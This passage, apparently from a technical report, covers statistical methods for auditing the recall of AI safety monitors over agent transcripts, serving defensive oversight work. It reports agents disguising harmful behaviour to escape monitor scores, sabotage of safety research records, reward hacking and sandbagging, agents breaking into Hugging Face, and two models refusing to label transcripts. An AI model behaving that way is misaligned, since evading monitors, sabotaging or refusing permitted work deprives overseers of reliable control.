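In stratified sampling, the evaluator draws a separate random sample from each stratum, scales up the positives found to the size of the stratum, and adds up the results. The simplest division is into flagged and unflagged cases. Shang and colleagues used it to monitor email classifiers at Yahoo, where they wanted margins of error of at most 5 points for both precision and recall. Let k be the number of flagged emails divided by the number of unflagged ones, π₁ the precision, and π₀ the share of positives among unflagged emails. Then

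recall = 1 ÷ (1 + π₀ ÷ (k × π₁))

The operator knows k without any labels, so reviewers only have to estimate π₁ and π₀. If they read n₁ flagged and n₀ unflagged emails, the margin of error on precision is 1.96 × √(π₁(1 − π₁) ÷ n₁), which always shrinks as n₁ grows. The margin on recall depends on both samples, through the variance of the logarithm of π₀ ÷ π₁:

(1 − π₁) ÷ (n₁π₁) + (1 − π₀) ÷ (n₀π₀)

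On a fixed budget, every extra flagged email reduces the first term and increases the second. The over-sampling ratio s is the factor by which n₁ ÷ n₀ exceeds k. Shang and colleagues prove that the variance of estimated recall is lowest at

s = (1 ÷ k) × √(odds of π₀ ÷ odds of π₁)

where the odds of a proportion π are π ÷ (1 − π). Their illustrative classifier has a precision of 86%, a recall of 56% and a k of 0.033, which gives an optimal s of 1.82. The table applies their formulas to a budget of 5,000 emails.

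| Design | Flagged emails read | Margin on precision | Margin on recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample, k not used | 160 | 5.3 points | 6.2 points |
| Strata in natural proportions (s = 1) | 160 | 5.3 points | 4.8 points |
| Optimal for recall (s = 1.82) | 284 | 4.0 points | 4.8 points |
| Heavy over-sampling (s = 10) | 1,240 | 1.9 points | 5.2 points |

Nearly all the improvement in the recall estimate comes from using the known value of k, which requires no extra reviews. Over-sampling mainly improves the precision estimate, and even heavy over-sampling does little harm to the recall estimate. For a very similar production classifier, Shang and colleagues calculate that reviewing 265 flagged and 4,340 unflagged emails would meet both targets. A simple random sample analysed without k would need about 7,700 emails.

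In the running example, where precision is 4% and only one unflagged transcript in 49,900 is harmful, the optimal s is about 11. Even with this much over-sampling, flagged transcripts would take up only 107 of 5,000 reviews because they are so scarce. Reviewers need to read the other flagged transcripts to stop harm, but not to estimate recall. The formula is only a rough guide here, because its normal approximation needs at least five or ten cases in each cell of the confusion matrix, and 4,893 unflagged reviews would find an average of 0.1 misses. In the simulations by Shang and colleagues, 95% intervals from the formula covered the true recall 93.6% to 96.1% of the time, but those samples contained about ten or more misses on average.

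### Dividing the unflagged cases by score

Most of the budget should therefore go to unflagged transcripts, and the evaluator can divide these further by score. If a stratum has N cases, of which a share p are positive, and reviewers read n of them, the stratum adds

N² × (1 − n ÷ N) × p(1 − p) ÷ n

to the variance of the estimated number of misses. For a fixed total number of reviews, the variance is lowest when each stratum's n is proportional to N × √(p(1 − p)), a rule known as Neyman allocation. (The rule ignores the possibility that a stratum is too small to supply its quota.) When positives are rare, this is close to the square root of N times the number of positives in the stratum. A large stratum with few misses can therefore still deserve many reviews.

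Suppose that 15 of the 20 misses are in a borderline group of 8,000 transcripts just below the threshold, and the other five are in a low-score group of the remaining 990,000. Multiplying each group's misses by its number of transcripts and taking the square root gives 346 and 2,225, so Neyman allocation assigns about 670 of 5,000 reviews to the borderline group and 4,330 to the low-score group. Reviewers would read about one in 12 borderline transcripts and one in 229 low-score transcripts.

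Many evaluators would focus much more on the borderline group, for instance by reading 4,000 transcripts there and 1,000 in the low-score group. The table compares the two designs with a simple random audit. The last column gives the lowest plausible recall, at roughly 95% confidence, if reviewers find no misses in the low-score group (or none at all in the simple audit).

| Design | Borderline / low-score reviews | Most common outcome | Standard error of estimated misses | Recall is at least |
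|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | 40 / 4,960 | no miss, estimate 100% | 63 | 12% |
| Neyman allocation | 670 / 4,330 | one borderline miss, estimate 87% | 36 | 10% |
| Concentrated | 4,000 / 1,000 | seven or eight borderline misses, estimate near 84% | 70 | 3% |

The concentrated design usually gives the best estimate of recall. Reviewers read half of the borderline group, find about half of its 15 misses and double the count. In about 96% of such audits, the recall estimate is between 78% and 91%, close to the true 80%. But the design also has the largest standard error, because there is a 0.5% chance that reviewers find one of the five low-score misses. That miss would count as 990 misses, and the recall estimate would drop to about 7%. The estimated number of misses is right on average only because the average includes these rare, large overestimates.

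The concentrated design also gives the weakest guarantee on recall. By the rule of three, if reviewers find no misses in 1,000 low-score transcripts, the miss rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or about 2,970 misses among 990,000. Adding the 15 estimated borderline misses, recall could be as low as 80 ÷ 3,065, or about 3%. A bootstrap or normal interval would not show this uncertainty, because both methods estimate zero sampling error when a sample contains no misses.

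If the evaluator assumes that low-score transcripts are harmful no more often than borderline ones, the minimum rises only to 4%. To show a recall of 50%, the evaluator would need to establish that the harm rate is at least 29 times lower in the low-score group than in the borderline group. The true ratio in the example is about 370, but 1,000 reviews that find no harm cannot establish it.

The estimate can also be badly wrong if the score is less informative than the evaluator thinks. Suppose only five of the misses are borderline and the other 15 have low scores, perhaps because those agents hid what they were doing. The concentrated audit would typically put recall at 94%, with a normal interval of roughly 90% to 99%, although the true figure is still 80%. Reviewers would find any of the 15 low-score misses only 1.5% of the time. A score from a second, unrelated monitor might be a better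 guide to these misses, since the first monitor has already given them low scores.

With a larger budget, stratification can also strengthen the guarantee. Suppose reviewers read all 8,000 borderline transcripts and 45,700 low-score ones. They find all 15 borderline misses, and they can claim a recall of at least 50% if they find no low-score misses, which happens 79% of the time. A simple random audit of the same total size supports that claim only if it finds no misses, which happens 33% of the time. Reviewing the whole borderline group gives an exact count of most of the misses, so the audit of the remaining transcripts is more likely to find none.

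#### Allocating reviews before any labels exist

Neyman allocation requires the positive rate in each stratum, which is what the evaluator is trying to find out. The evaluator can use scores instead. If a case's score s is an estimated probability, its label has an estimated variance of s(1 − s), and strata with a higher average variance get more reviews. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) tested this rule on systems whose outputs people rate as acceptable or not. For one system, human labels did not vary within any of the five lowest-scoring strata, so it was right to move reviews to other strata. For another, people accepted only 77% of the cases in the highest-scoring stratum, and the rule gave that stratum too few reviews because the scores understated how much its labels varied. Similarly, if a safety monitor gives some harmful transcripts very low scores, the rule could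 assign too few reviews to the low-scoring strata.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a similar heuristic that estimates each stratum's variability using only an AI judge's labels. It also describes a more cautious option, which is to sample strata in proportion to their size. Unequal allocation sometimes reduces the number of human reviews only modestly. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) calculates a reduction of at most 12.9% in a two-stratum design where the judge's scores explain 80% of the variance in one stratum and 10% in the other. That design uses ratings that people can easily collect in every stratum, so the result is little evidence of how much unequal allocation would help when positives are rare.

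### A separate probability for every case

Importance sampling goes further than stratification by giving each case its own probability of selection. *Crowdsourcing with Contextual Uncertainty* (Nguyen et al., 2022) describes a system at Meta that samples content with weights based on a classifier's score, sends it to human reviewers, and uses their labels to estimate prevalence and recalibrate the classifier.

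Marchant and Rubinstein derive the selection probabilities that minimise the variance of a wide range of measures in large samples. For recall, their formula makes the chance of drawing a case proportional to

- √(probability of harm) × (1 − recall) if the monitor flagged it
- √(probability of harm) × recall if it did not.

At a recall of 80%, an unflagged transcript is four times as likely to be drawn for review as a flagged one with the same probability of being harmful, because one miss changes the recall estimate more than one catch does when most positives are caught. In the running example, 5,000 draws would include about 190 flagged transcripts, 650 borderline ones and 4,160 low-score ones, which is close to the Neyman allocation.

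The formula requires the recall and every case's probability of harm, which are both unknown in advance. Adaptive importance sampling starts with guesses for both and improves them as labels arrive.

1. Sort the cases into blocks by score, and use the scores as initial estimates of how often each block is positive.
2. Calculate selection probabilities from the current estimates and draw a small batch.
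3. Have reviewers label the batch. Record each case's weight, which is its probability under simple random sampling divided by the probability with which it was actually drawn.
4. Update the estimated positive rate of each block, then return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

The evaluator then estimates recall by inverse-probability weighting, as before. Each case keeps the weight from the round in which it was drawn, so later changes to the selection probabilities do not bias the earlier data. Marchant and Rubinstein arrange the blocks in a tree, so that a label in one block also shifts the estimates for neighbouring blocks. Their model never sets an unreviewed case's probability of harm to zero, and a small minimum value keeps the other factor in the formula above zero, so every unreviewed case can still be drawn.

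As the number of labels grows, the estimate provably converges to the true value with probability one, provided that every relevant case can be drawn and the weights do not become too extreme. It also approaches a normal distribution, which gives approximate confidence intervals. Neither result establishes how many labels are enough. If a model wrongly assigns a tiny probability of harm to harmful cases with low scores, the conditions still hold, but reviewers may have to read an enormous number of cases before finding one.

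When reviewers always give the same case the same label, the practical version of the method uses the estimated probability of harm instead of its square root, which concentrates the draws further. If the model's estimates matched the true rates in the running example's three groups, only an eighth of the draws would go to the 990,000 low-score transcripts.

#### How much the score has to know

The large-sample formulas show how strongly the gain depends on the score. The table gives the standard error of recall for 5,000 draws from all traffic in the running example. These figures are useful only for comparison, because a normal approximation is unreliable with so few positives.

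| What the score reveals | Standard error of recall |
|---|---|
| Nothing (simple random sampling) | 57 points |
| The positive rates of the flagged, borderline and low-score groups | 30 points |
| Exactly which transcripts are harmful | 0.5 points |

The last row is only a theoretical limit, because an evaluator who knew exactly which transcripts were harmful would not need an audit. The limit is not zero because recall compares two kinds of positive, and chance still affects how many of each are drawn. Dividing the traffic into three groups roughly halves the standard error, as would doing between three and four times as many reviews, but the estimate is still far too imprecise to support a safety claim.

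#### Measured gains over other methods

Marchant and Rubinstein tested their method on seven data sets with known labels. The most unbalanced set had one positive for every 3,381 negatives. They compared the method with simple random sampling, stratified sampling in natural proportions, ordinary importance sampling with fixed probabilities, and OASIS, an earlier adaptive method of their own. They ran each experiment 1,000 times.

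One data set contained 53,753 pairs of product records, of which about one in 1,000 referred to the same product. On this data set, random and stratified sampling had at least ten times the mean squared error of the methods that favoured likely positives. After 2,000 labels, the proposed method had the lowest error or tied for it on six of the seven data sets, but fixed importance sampling did about as well when the classifier's scores were accurate. Random sampling was competitive on the data set with nearly equal numbers of positives and negatives.

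These experiments are good evidence that importance sampling reduces the number of labels needed when scores are informative. But they compared methods on estimating F1, accuracy and precision–recall curves, not recall alone. The stratified baseline also sampled each stratum in proportion to its size, so the results do not show that adaptive sampling beats a good Neyman allocation.

### When nobody looks below the threshold

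*Classifier Performance Estimation with Unbalanced, Partially Labeled Data* (Miller, Vila and colleagues, 2018) studies how to estimate performance when operators investigate only cases that score above a threshold. It focuses on recall and on how quickly precision changes as recall changes, which indicates how many more false alarms an operator would have to accept to catch more positives. In the paper's simulations, labelling outliers gave better estimates than labelling cases at random, and often did as well as an adaptive method that tried to choose the best cases to label. Results on real anomaly-detection data supported the approach.

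The method uses mixtures of normal distributions to model the scores of positives and of negatives. It estimates recall as the share of the positive distribution that lies above the threshold. The part below the threshold is an extrapolation. If harmful transcripts formed one bell-shaped group, the 80 flagged ones would contain useful information about the 20 missed ones. But if some attackers disguise their agents' behaviour, their transcripts may form a separate group with low scores, and the labelled cases above the threshold provide no evidence of it. Marchant and Rubinstein similarly warn that the strong assumptions of another method that models the scores can bias its estimates.

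*Low-Shot Validation* (Poms, Sarukkai and colleagues, 2021) compared a new adaptive method with that of Miller and colleagues for estimating the F1 of image classifiers from fewer than 300 labels, on categories that make up at most 0.1% of the images. The new method uses the labels collected so far to convert raw scores into probabilities, uses those probabilities to choose the next batch to label, and repeats. It matched the accuracy of competing methods with up to ten times fewer labels, and 100 labels could be enough for a variance of 0.005, or a standard error of about 7 points.

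Part of this efficiency comes from sampling only the highest-scoring cases. In round i, the method samples from the top 3 × (i + 1) × n cases, where n is the number of flagged cases. Poms and colleagues acknowledge that this may under-sample misses, but found that the reduction in variance far outweighed the slight bias. This restriction is sensible when nearly all positives have high scores and the goal is a good average estimate of F1.

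Narrowing review to the top-ranked transcripts is a poor choice for supporting a safety claim. In the running example, the fifth round would draw from the top 36,000 transcripts, and the other 964,000 would have no chance of review, which violates the positivity condition that weighting depends on. An evaluator using such a method should reserve part of the budget for a random sample of the remaining transcripts. Marchant and Rubinstein suggest mixing the targeted probabilities with uniform ones for a different reason, so that the same labels can later be used to estimate other measures.

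### Stopping rules from legal document review

Lawyers who must hand over the relevant documents in a case often work without a fixed budget. Software ranks the documents, reviewers read the top ones, and the software uses their decisions to rerank the rest. The lawyers need to know when they have found enough, commonly 80% of the relevant documents. Courts have sanctioned parties who failed to meet a stated target.

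Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, examine rules for when to stop a search. Under one widely used rule, reviewers label a random sample before the search starts, then stop once the search has found 80% of the relevant documents in that sample. On average, this rule stops the search too early. If the sample contains ten relevant documents, the search stops when it finds the eighth. Because the ten fall at random places in the order in which the search finds relevant documents, it has by then found an average of 8 ÷ 11, or 73%, of all relevant documents. In this example, the search stops short of its 80% target about 68% of the time.

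Lewis and colleagues propose a rule that fixes the required number of finds in advance. With r relevant documents in the sample and a target recall of t, the search continues until it has found j of them, where j is the smallest number for which

P(fewer than j catches out of r, if each has probability t) ≥ 95%

The search can reach the jth sample document too early only if at least j of the r sample documents are among the first t relevant documents. The rule keeps the probability of this at or below 5%, regardless of how well the software ranks documents.

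Lewis and colleagues point out that the same rule can set a classifier's threshold. For a monitor, the evaluator collects a random sample of positives and lowers the threshold until the monitor flags j of them. The table shows the requirements for 80% recall with 95% confidence. The last column is the number of transcripts reviewers would have to read to collect the sample at the running example's prevalence.

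| Positives in sample | Positives that must be flagged | Average recall at the resulting threshold | Transcripts to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 93% | 140,000 |
| 30 | 28 | 90% | 300,000 |
| 50 | 45 | 88% | 500,000 |
| 158 | 135 | 85% | 1.6 million |
| 457 | 380 | 83% | 4.6 million |

All the rows give the same guarantee, but a small sample forces the evaluator to overshoot the target, which can mean reviewing many more documents because the last positives are usually far apart in the ranking. For one of the nine document categories in Lewis and colleagues' experiments, the largest total amount of review over 100 random samples was 14 times higher with 14 positives than with 30. Increasing the sample from 21 to 22 positives also reduced the total review for most categories, because the evaluator must find all 21 but may miss one of the 22.

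#### Repeated looks at the same data

The common stopping rule fails because reviewers check the estimate repeatedly and stop at the first favourable result. The same problem affects any evaluator who watches the labels accumulate. Suppose a monitor's recall is 80%, and an evaluator wants to claim it is higher. The evaluator calculates a one-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson lower bound after 14, 22, 30, 37, 44 and 50 positives, and stops as soon as the bound exceeds 80%. Each check alone has at most a 5% chance of producing a false claim, but the chance that at least one of the six does is about 12%, and further checks would raise it.

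An ordinary confidence interval assumes that the sample size does not depend on the results. Here the evaluator stops early after a run of catches but continues after a miss, so the published samples are biased towards good results.

Repeated audits have the same effect. Lewis and colleagues describe review teams that stop searching when a random sample of the unread documents contains nothing relevant. If the sample does contain something relevant, they resume the search and test again later. If a monitor leaves 600 harmful transcripts unflagged, an audit of 5,000 has about a 5% chance of finding none of them. Suppose the operator makes an ineffective change after each audit that finds a miss, then draws a new sample. The chance of at least one clean audit in ten is then about 40%. Someone who sees only the clean audit would conclude that the monitor probably missed fewer than 600 harmful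 transcripts.

The simplest remedy is to choose the sample size in advance and calculate the interval once. An evaluator who wants to look several times can divide the permitted error among the planned checks. With six checks and a total error of 5%, each check is allowed 0.83%, and the monitor would have to catch 22 positives in a row instead of 14 to pass at the start. Adaptive importance sampling needs the same precautions, because its weights correct for using earlier labels to choose cases but not for stopping when the estimate looks good.

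A rule that requires a perfect result is also sensitive to reviewers' mistakes, as Lewis and colleagues note. Suppose one of the 14 transcripts labeled harmful in the sample is really harmless and has a score in the middle of the range. To flag all 14, the operator would have to lower the threshold until the monitor flagged about half of all traffic.

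## What if the labels are wrong or come from a model?

The calculations so far assumed that reviewers judge every transcript correctly. Almost all the transcripts in an audit for rare misses are harmless, so a reviewer who mislabels very few of them can still report more false misses than real ones.

The earlier audit of 49,900 unflagged transcripts contained one real miss. A reviewer who mislabels 0.1% of harmless transcripts as harmful adds about 50 false misses. Each of the 51 apparent misses represents 20 among all unflagged transcripts, so the evaluator estimates 1,020 misses and a recall of 7%, when the true recall is 80%. The table shows the average effect of different reviewer errors.

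| Reviewer's errors | Flagged transcripts judged harmful | Estimated misses | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Condemns 1 in 10,000 harmless transcripts | 80 | 120 | 40% |
| Condemns 1 in 1,000 harmless transcripts | 82 | 1,020 | 7% |
| Overlooks half of all harmful transcripts | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| Overlooks half of the missed ones only | 80 | 10 | 89% |

If reviewers overlook the same share of harmful transcripts among the flagged and the unflagged, those errors cancel out of the ratio. But they probably overlook a larger share of the unflagged ones, because a disguise that fools the monitor may also fool a person, and the estimate is then too high. Errors in which reviewers label harmless transcripts as harmful don't cancel out, because there are about 500 times as many unflagged transcripts as flged ones. Each such error on an unflagged transcript counts as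 a false miss, and real misses would outnumber false ones only if reviewers mislabeled fewer than one in 50,000 harmless transcripts.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If the evaluator knows how often the reviewer errs, simple algebra removes the average effect of the errors. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for disease surveys that use imperfect tests. Let π be the true rate of harmful transcripts among the unflagged ones and p the rate the reviewer reports. The reviewer's sensitivity s is the share of harmful transcripts they recognise, and their specificity c is the share of harmless transcripts they judge harmless. Reported cases are either real or false, so

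p = s × π + (1 − c) × (1 − π)

Collecting the terms in π gives p = π × (s + c − 1) + (1 − c), and therefore

π = (p + c − 1) ÷ (s + c − 1)

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* points out that the formula is undefined when s equals 1 − c. Such a reviewer labels harmful and harmless cases as harmful at the same rate, so their labels contain no information about prevalence.

In the audit, p is 51 ÷ 49,900, or 0.1022%. With a specificity of 99.9% and perfect sensitivity, the corrected rate is about 0.0022%, or 22 misses among the 998,000 unflagged transcripts. Recall is then 78%, close to the truth. But the numerator is the difference between two nearly equal numbers, so it depends heavily on the assumed specificity.

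| Assumed specificity | Corrected number of misses | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 99.89% | −78 | impossible |
| 99.90% | 22 | 78% |
| 99.91% | 122 | 40% |

An error of 0.01 percentage points in the specificity changes the estimated number of misses by 100, five times the true number. To estimate the specificity with a standard error that small, the evaluator would need about 100,000 transcripts already known to be harmless, twice as many as in the audit.

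Even if the evaluator knows the reviewer's specificity exactly, the number of false misses varies by about seven from one audit to the next, and each counts as 20 misses. With 51 apparent misses, the exact upper 95% limit after the correction is about 290 misses, so the evaluator can claim a recall of only 22%. With a perfect reviewer who found the one real miss, the evaluator could claim 46%.

In *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, a letter about Covid-19 antibody surveys, Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020) criticise the correction because it often gives negative estimates and treats the test's accuracy as known when researchers have only estimated it. The first problem occurred in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which used an AI judge to check whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the study estimated the judge's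 specificity from three labelled items, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

Resampling the reviewer's error rates inside the bootstrap addresses the second weakness. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this for an AI judge that correctly identified 61 of 70 positives and 91 of 94 negatives. The resulting intervals include the uncertainty from the small calibration set. They still depend on the judge's error rates being the same everywhere, but the study applied those rates to comparisons between human reviewers, which the calibration set did not include.

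### Reviewing every apparent miss again

A second review is usually more practical than a correction. Having a more experienced reviewer reread the 51 apparent misses adds only 0.1% to the amount of reading. With so few cases, the reviewer can spend hours on each one or ask the people whose agent it was. If the second reviewer wrongly confirms one of the 50 false misses, the estimate is 40 misses and a recall of 67%, which is far better than the estimate of 7% without a second review.

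The second reviewer should judge without seeing the first verdict. In the catalogue study, labellers saw the AI judge's answer on the labelling form, which the paper acknowledges pulls human labels towards the judge. The TREC Legal Track, the competition from which Webber took his recall data, let search teams appeal against first reviewers' labels. In 2009, the senior lawyers who decided the appeals could read the teams' arguments, and 78% of appeals succeeded. In 2010, the lawyers ruled without seeing the arguments, and 38% succeeded. The success rate may have been higher in 2009 because the arguments swayed the lawyers, or because the teams used them to point out content the lawyers would otherwise have overlooked.

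Rereading only the apparent misses also favours the monitor, because the second reviewer's corrections can only raise recall. Medical laboratories face the same problem when they retest only the samples on which a new test disagrees with the reference method. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* investigated such disagreements but did not use the results to recalculate the test's performance. A safety evaluator can't leave 50 false misses in the count, but can make the procedure fairer by also having someone reread the roughly 82 flagged transcripts judged harmful.

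Rereading apparent misses cannot recover a harmful transcript that the first reviewer passed as harmless. Suppose the audit of 49,900 ends with no confirmed misses. If the first reviewer recognises every harmful transcript, up to about 60 misses remain plausible by the rule of three. Otherwise, the evaluator has to divide the 60 by the reviewer's sensitivity.

| First reviewer recognises | Misses still plausible | Recall is at least |
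|---|---|---|
| All harmful transcripts | 60 | 57% |
| 80% | 75 | 52% |
| 50% | 120 | 40% |
| 20% | 300 | 21% |

The audit doesn't show which row applies. To find out by rereading, the second reviewer would have to check the transcripts judged harmless, and the whole audit contained, on average, only one harmful transcript to overlook.

### Estimation without a perfect reviewer

Sometimes no reviewer is accurate enough to serve as the reference. Latent-class models treat the true label as an unobserved variable and use the pattern of agreement among several reviewers to estimate both that label and each reviewer's error rates.

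Siu Hui and Stephen Walter showed in 1980 how this works with two tests and two populations that have different prevalences. An evaluator could use the flagged and unflagged transcripts as the populations and have two reviewers read samples from both. In each group, the probability that both reviewers judge a transcript harmful is

π × s₁ × s₂ + (1 − π) × (1 − c₁) × (1 − c₂)

The other three combinations of verdicts have similar equations. The four shares add up to 100%, so each group gives three independent numbers, and two groups give six. There are also six unknowns: a prevalence for each group, and a sensitivity and a specificity for each reviewer. With a single group, there would be only three numbers for five unknowns.

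Philip Dawid and Allan Skene's method from 1979 combines the labels of many reviewers in four steps.

1. Use the share of reviewers who judged a case harmful as its provisional probability of harm.
2. Estimate the prevalence and each reviewer's error rates from these probabilities.
3. Recalculate each case's probability by Bayes' rule, which gives more weight to reviewers with low error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

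The Hui–Walter calculation assumes that reviewers err at the same rates in both groups, which is doubtful if the monitor misses the transcripts that are hardest to judge. Both methods, in their basic form, also assume that reviewers err independently given the true label. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* explains that medical tests often violate this assumption because several tests may measure the same substance, or all of them may work poorly on mild cases. Similarly, reviewers may all mistake an authorised security exercise for an attack, or a well-disguised theft for harmless activity.

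When positives are rare, errors that reviewers share can badly distort the recall estimate. Suppose each of two reviewers wrongly labels 50 of the harmless transcripts in the audit as harmful. If they err independently, they will almost never make this mistake on the same transcript, so one that both label harmful almost certainly is. But if ten of the errors coincide, a model that assumes independence counts those ten transcripts as harmful. Adding the one real miss gives 11 misses, or 220 after weighting, and an estimated recall of 27%. Harmful transcripts that both reviewers overlook can't be detected from the verdicts, which are the same as for a harmless transcript.

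In the simulations of *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, wrongly assuming independence biased the estimates and gave intervals with poor coverage. Assuming independence was still much better than treating an imperfect test as the truth. More complicated models allow for dependence, for instance by adding a term for each pair of tests whose errors may coincide. *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* describes the constraints these terms need to keep every probability between zero and one. The terms also add unknowns, so the analyst needs more reviewers or some prior knowledge of which reviewers err together.

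#### Panels of AI judges

Adding more AI judges helps little if they make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. By the design effect that applies to linked transcripts, nine such judges provide as much information as 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that number above 2.6.

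All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, compared with 99.99% expected under independence. Dawid–Skene and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a similar pattern when judges chose the better of two responses. Ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The correlation between a frontier model's errors and a small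 open model's was only 0.07.

These correlations come from tasks on which errors are common, so the figures for agent transcripts will probably differ, but they show how much it matters that a second reviewer's errors are independent of the first's. In the table, each judge wrongly labels 0.1% of harmless transcripts as harmful, both recognise the one real miss in the audit, and the evaluator counts only the transcripts that both label as harmful.

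| Correlation of the two judges' errors | False misses that survive | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 79% |
| 0.07 | 3.5 | 47% |
| 0.21 | 11 | 26% |
| 0.56 | 28 | 12% |

### How accurate are human and AI reviewers?

Reviewers disagree even on ordinary documents. In a study by Herbert Roitblat and colleagues, two teams of professional reviewers independently read the same 5,000 documents for a regulatory request. Their agreement on relevant documents implies that both teams chose only about 28% of the documents that at least one team marked relevant. Falk Scholer and colleagues found that assessors contradicted their earlier judgement about 15% of the time when they saw a document again.

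Deliberate concealment makes the task harder. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) asked 25 people to judge whether records of AI safety experiments had been sabotaged. An expert researcher had produced 10 honest records and 12 sabotaged ones. The auditors had 90 minutes of working time per record, could rerun the code, and received AI assistance. After each audit, they estimated how likely sabotage was.

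| | Sabotaged | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Rated at 50% or more | 30 | 17 |
| Rated below 50% | 25 | 32 |
| All audits | 55 | 49 |

Sensitivity was therefore 55%, the false positive rate was 35%, and 60% of the verdicts were right. The area under the ROC curve was 0.59, with a 95% interval of 0.37 to 0.77, which includes the 0.5 expected from random guessing. Shenoy and colleagues calculate that if 1% of records were sabotaged and the error rates stayed the same, only about 1.6% of flagged records would be real cases. The Rogan–Gladen formula could not make such labels usable, because its denominator would be 0.55 + 0.65 − 1, or 0.20, which multiplies every error in the numerator by five.

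The auditors knew that half the records were sabotaged, so they might flag fewer in a stream where they expected almost none. One person created all the sabotage, and the 104 audits cover only 22 records. The results are therefore poor evidence of how well reviewers would do on other material, but they show that expert labels can't be assumed to be a sound reference. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 did somewhat better than the human auditors, with areas of 0.74 and 0.73, although the intervals for the differences included zero.

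#### AI judges reading agent logs

After AI agents broke into the model-sharing company Hugging Face in July 2026, the research organisation METR had to investigate about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. It used AI models for much of the reading, at a cost of roughly $400,000. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) quotes METR's warning that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. This error would recur whenever an agent gave a plausible account of what it was doing.

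Hall and Thompson tested five models on MALT, a METR collection of agent transcripts that people had reviewed for misbehaviour. At a false positive rate of 5%, the strongest models caught nearly all the reward hacking, in which an agent cheats on its task, and around 80% of the sandbagging, in which it hides what it can do. Getting the models to catch more also produced more false alarms. Two further models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to label the transcripts.

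Hall and Thompson conclude that the models aren't suited to catching nearly every case of bad behaviour but appear extremely useful for estimating how common it is. That usefulness depends on the behaviour being fairly common. In the running example, a judge with 80% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate would flag 16 of the 20 misses and about 49,900 harmless transcripts. An error of 0.1 percentage points in the assumed false positive rate would change the estimated number of misses by more than 1,000.

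### Correcting an AI judge with a few human labels

Several recent papers propose using a small human-labelled set to correct AI labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) both use the Rogan–Gladen formula, with the AI judge in place of the medical test. They estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from the human-labelled set.

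If the judge reads M transcripts and people have labelled n₁ harmful and n₀ harmless ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[p(1 − p) ÷ M + π² × s(1 − s) ÷ n₁ + (1 − π)² × c(1 − c) ÷ n₀] ÷ (s + c − 1)²

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) concludes that more automated judgements shrink only the first term. The other two depend on human labels, and the last term dominates when π is tiny. With 5,000 verified harmless transcripts, a 5% false positive rate has a standard error of 0.31 percentage points, which becomes a standard error of about 4,100 misses after the correction. Reducing that to 20 misses would take about 200 million verified harmless transcripts.

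The judge is more useful as a filter for human reviewers. Suppose people read all of the roughly 49,900 unflagged transcripts that the judge marks positive, and a second review removes the false misses. They find 16 of the 20 misses, whereas the random audit takes about as much reading and finds one on average. Dividing 16 by the judge's sensitivity of 80% gives the correct total of 20.

That last step needs the judge's sensitivity on transcripts that the monitor missed. If the judge detects eight out of ten such transcripts, the exact interval for its sensitivity is 44% to 97%, which gives between 16 and 36 misses and a recall of 69% to 83%. But reviewers would have to read about half of the 998,000 unflagged transcripts to find ten misses without using the judge. They could estimate sensitivity from the 80 flagged positives instead, but only by assuming that the judge detects harm equally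 well whether or not the monitor flagged it. That assumption is as doubtful here as in the audit of Ash's conversations.

#### Prediction-powered inference

Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference in 2023. It uses cheap predictions to sharpen an estimate from human labels without assuming that the predictions are accurate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the later version, PPI++, as

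estimated rate = human rate in the labelled sample + λ × (judge's rate in all cases − judge's rate in the labelled sample)

If the judge flags a smaller share of transcripts in the labelled sample than in the traffic as a whole, the sample probably contains unusually few harmful ones, and the second term raises the estimate. The evaluator chooses λ to minimise the estimate's variance. Setting λ to one gives the original method, while setting it to zero leaves the judge out of the estimate.

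The method requires the labelled cases to be a random sample of the traffic in question. Rogan–Gladen is more flexible because, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, its calibration set can in principle serve for several models, provided that the judge's error rates stay the same. An evaluator could therefore fill that set with harmful transcripts from elsewhere, but would have to defend the assumption that the judge's error rate on them is the same as on harmful transcripts in the traffic.

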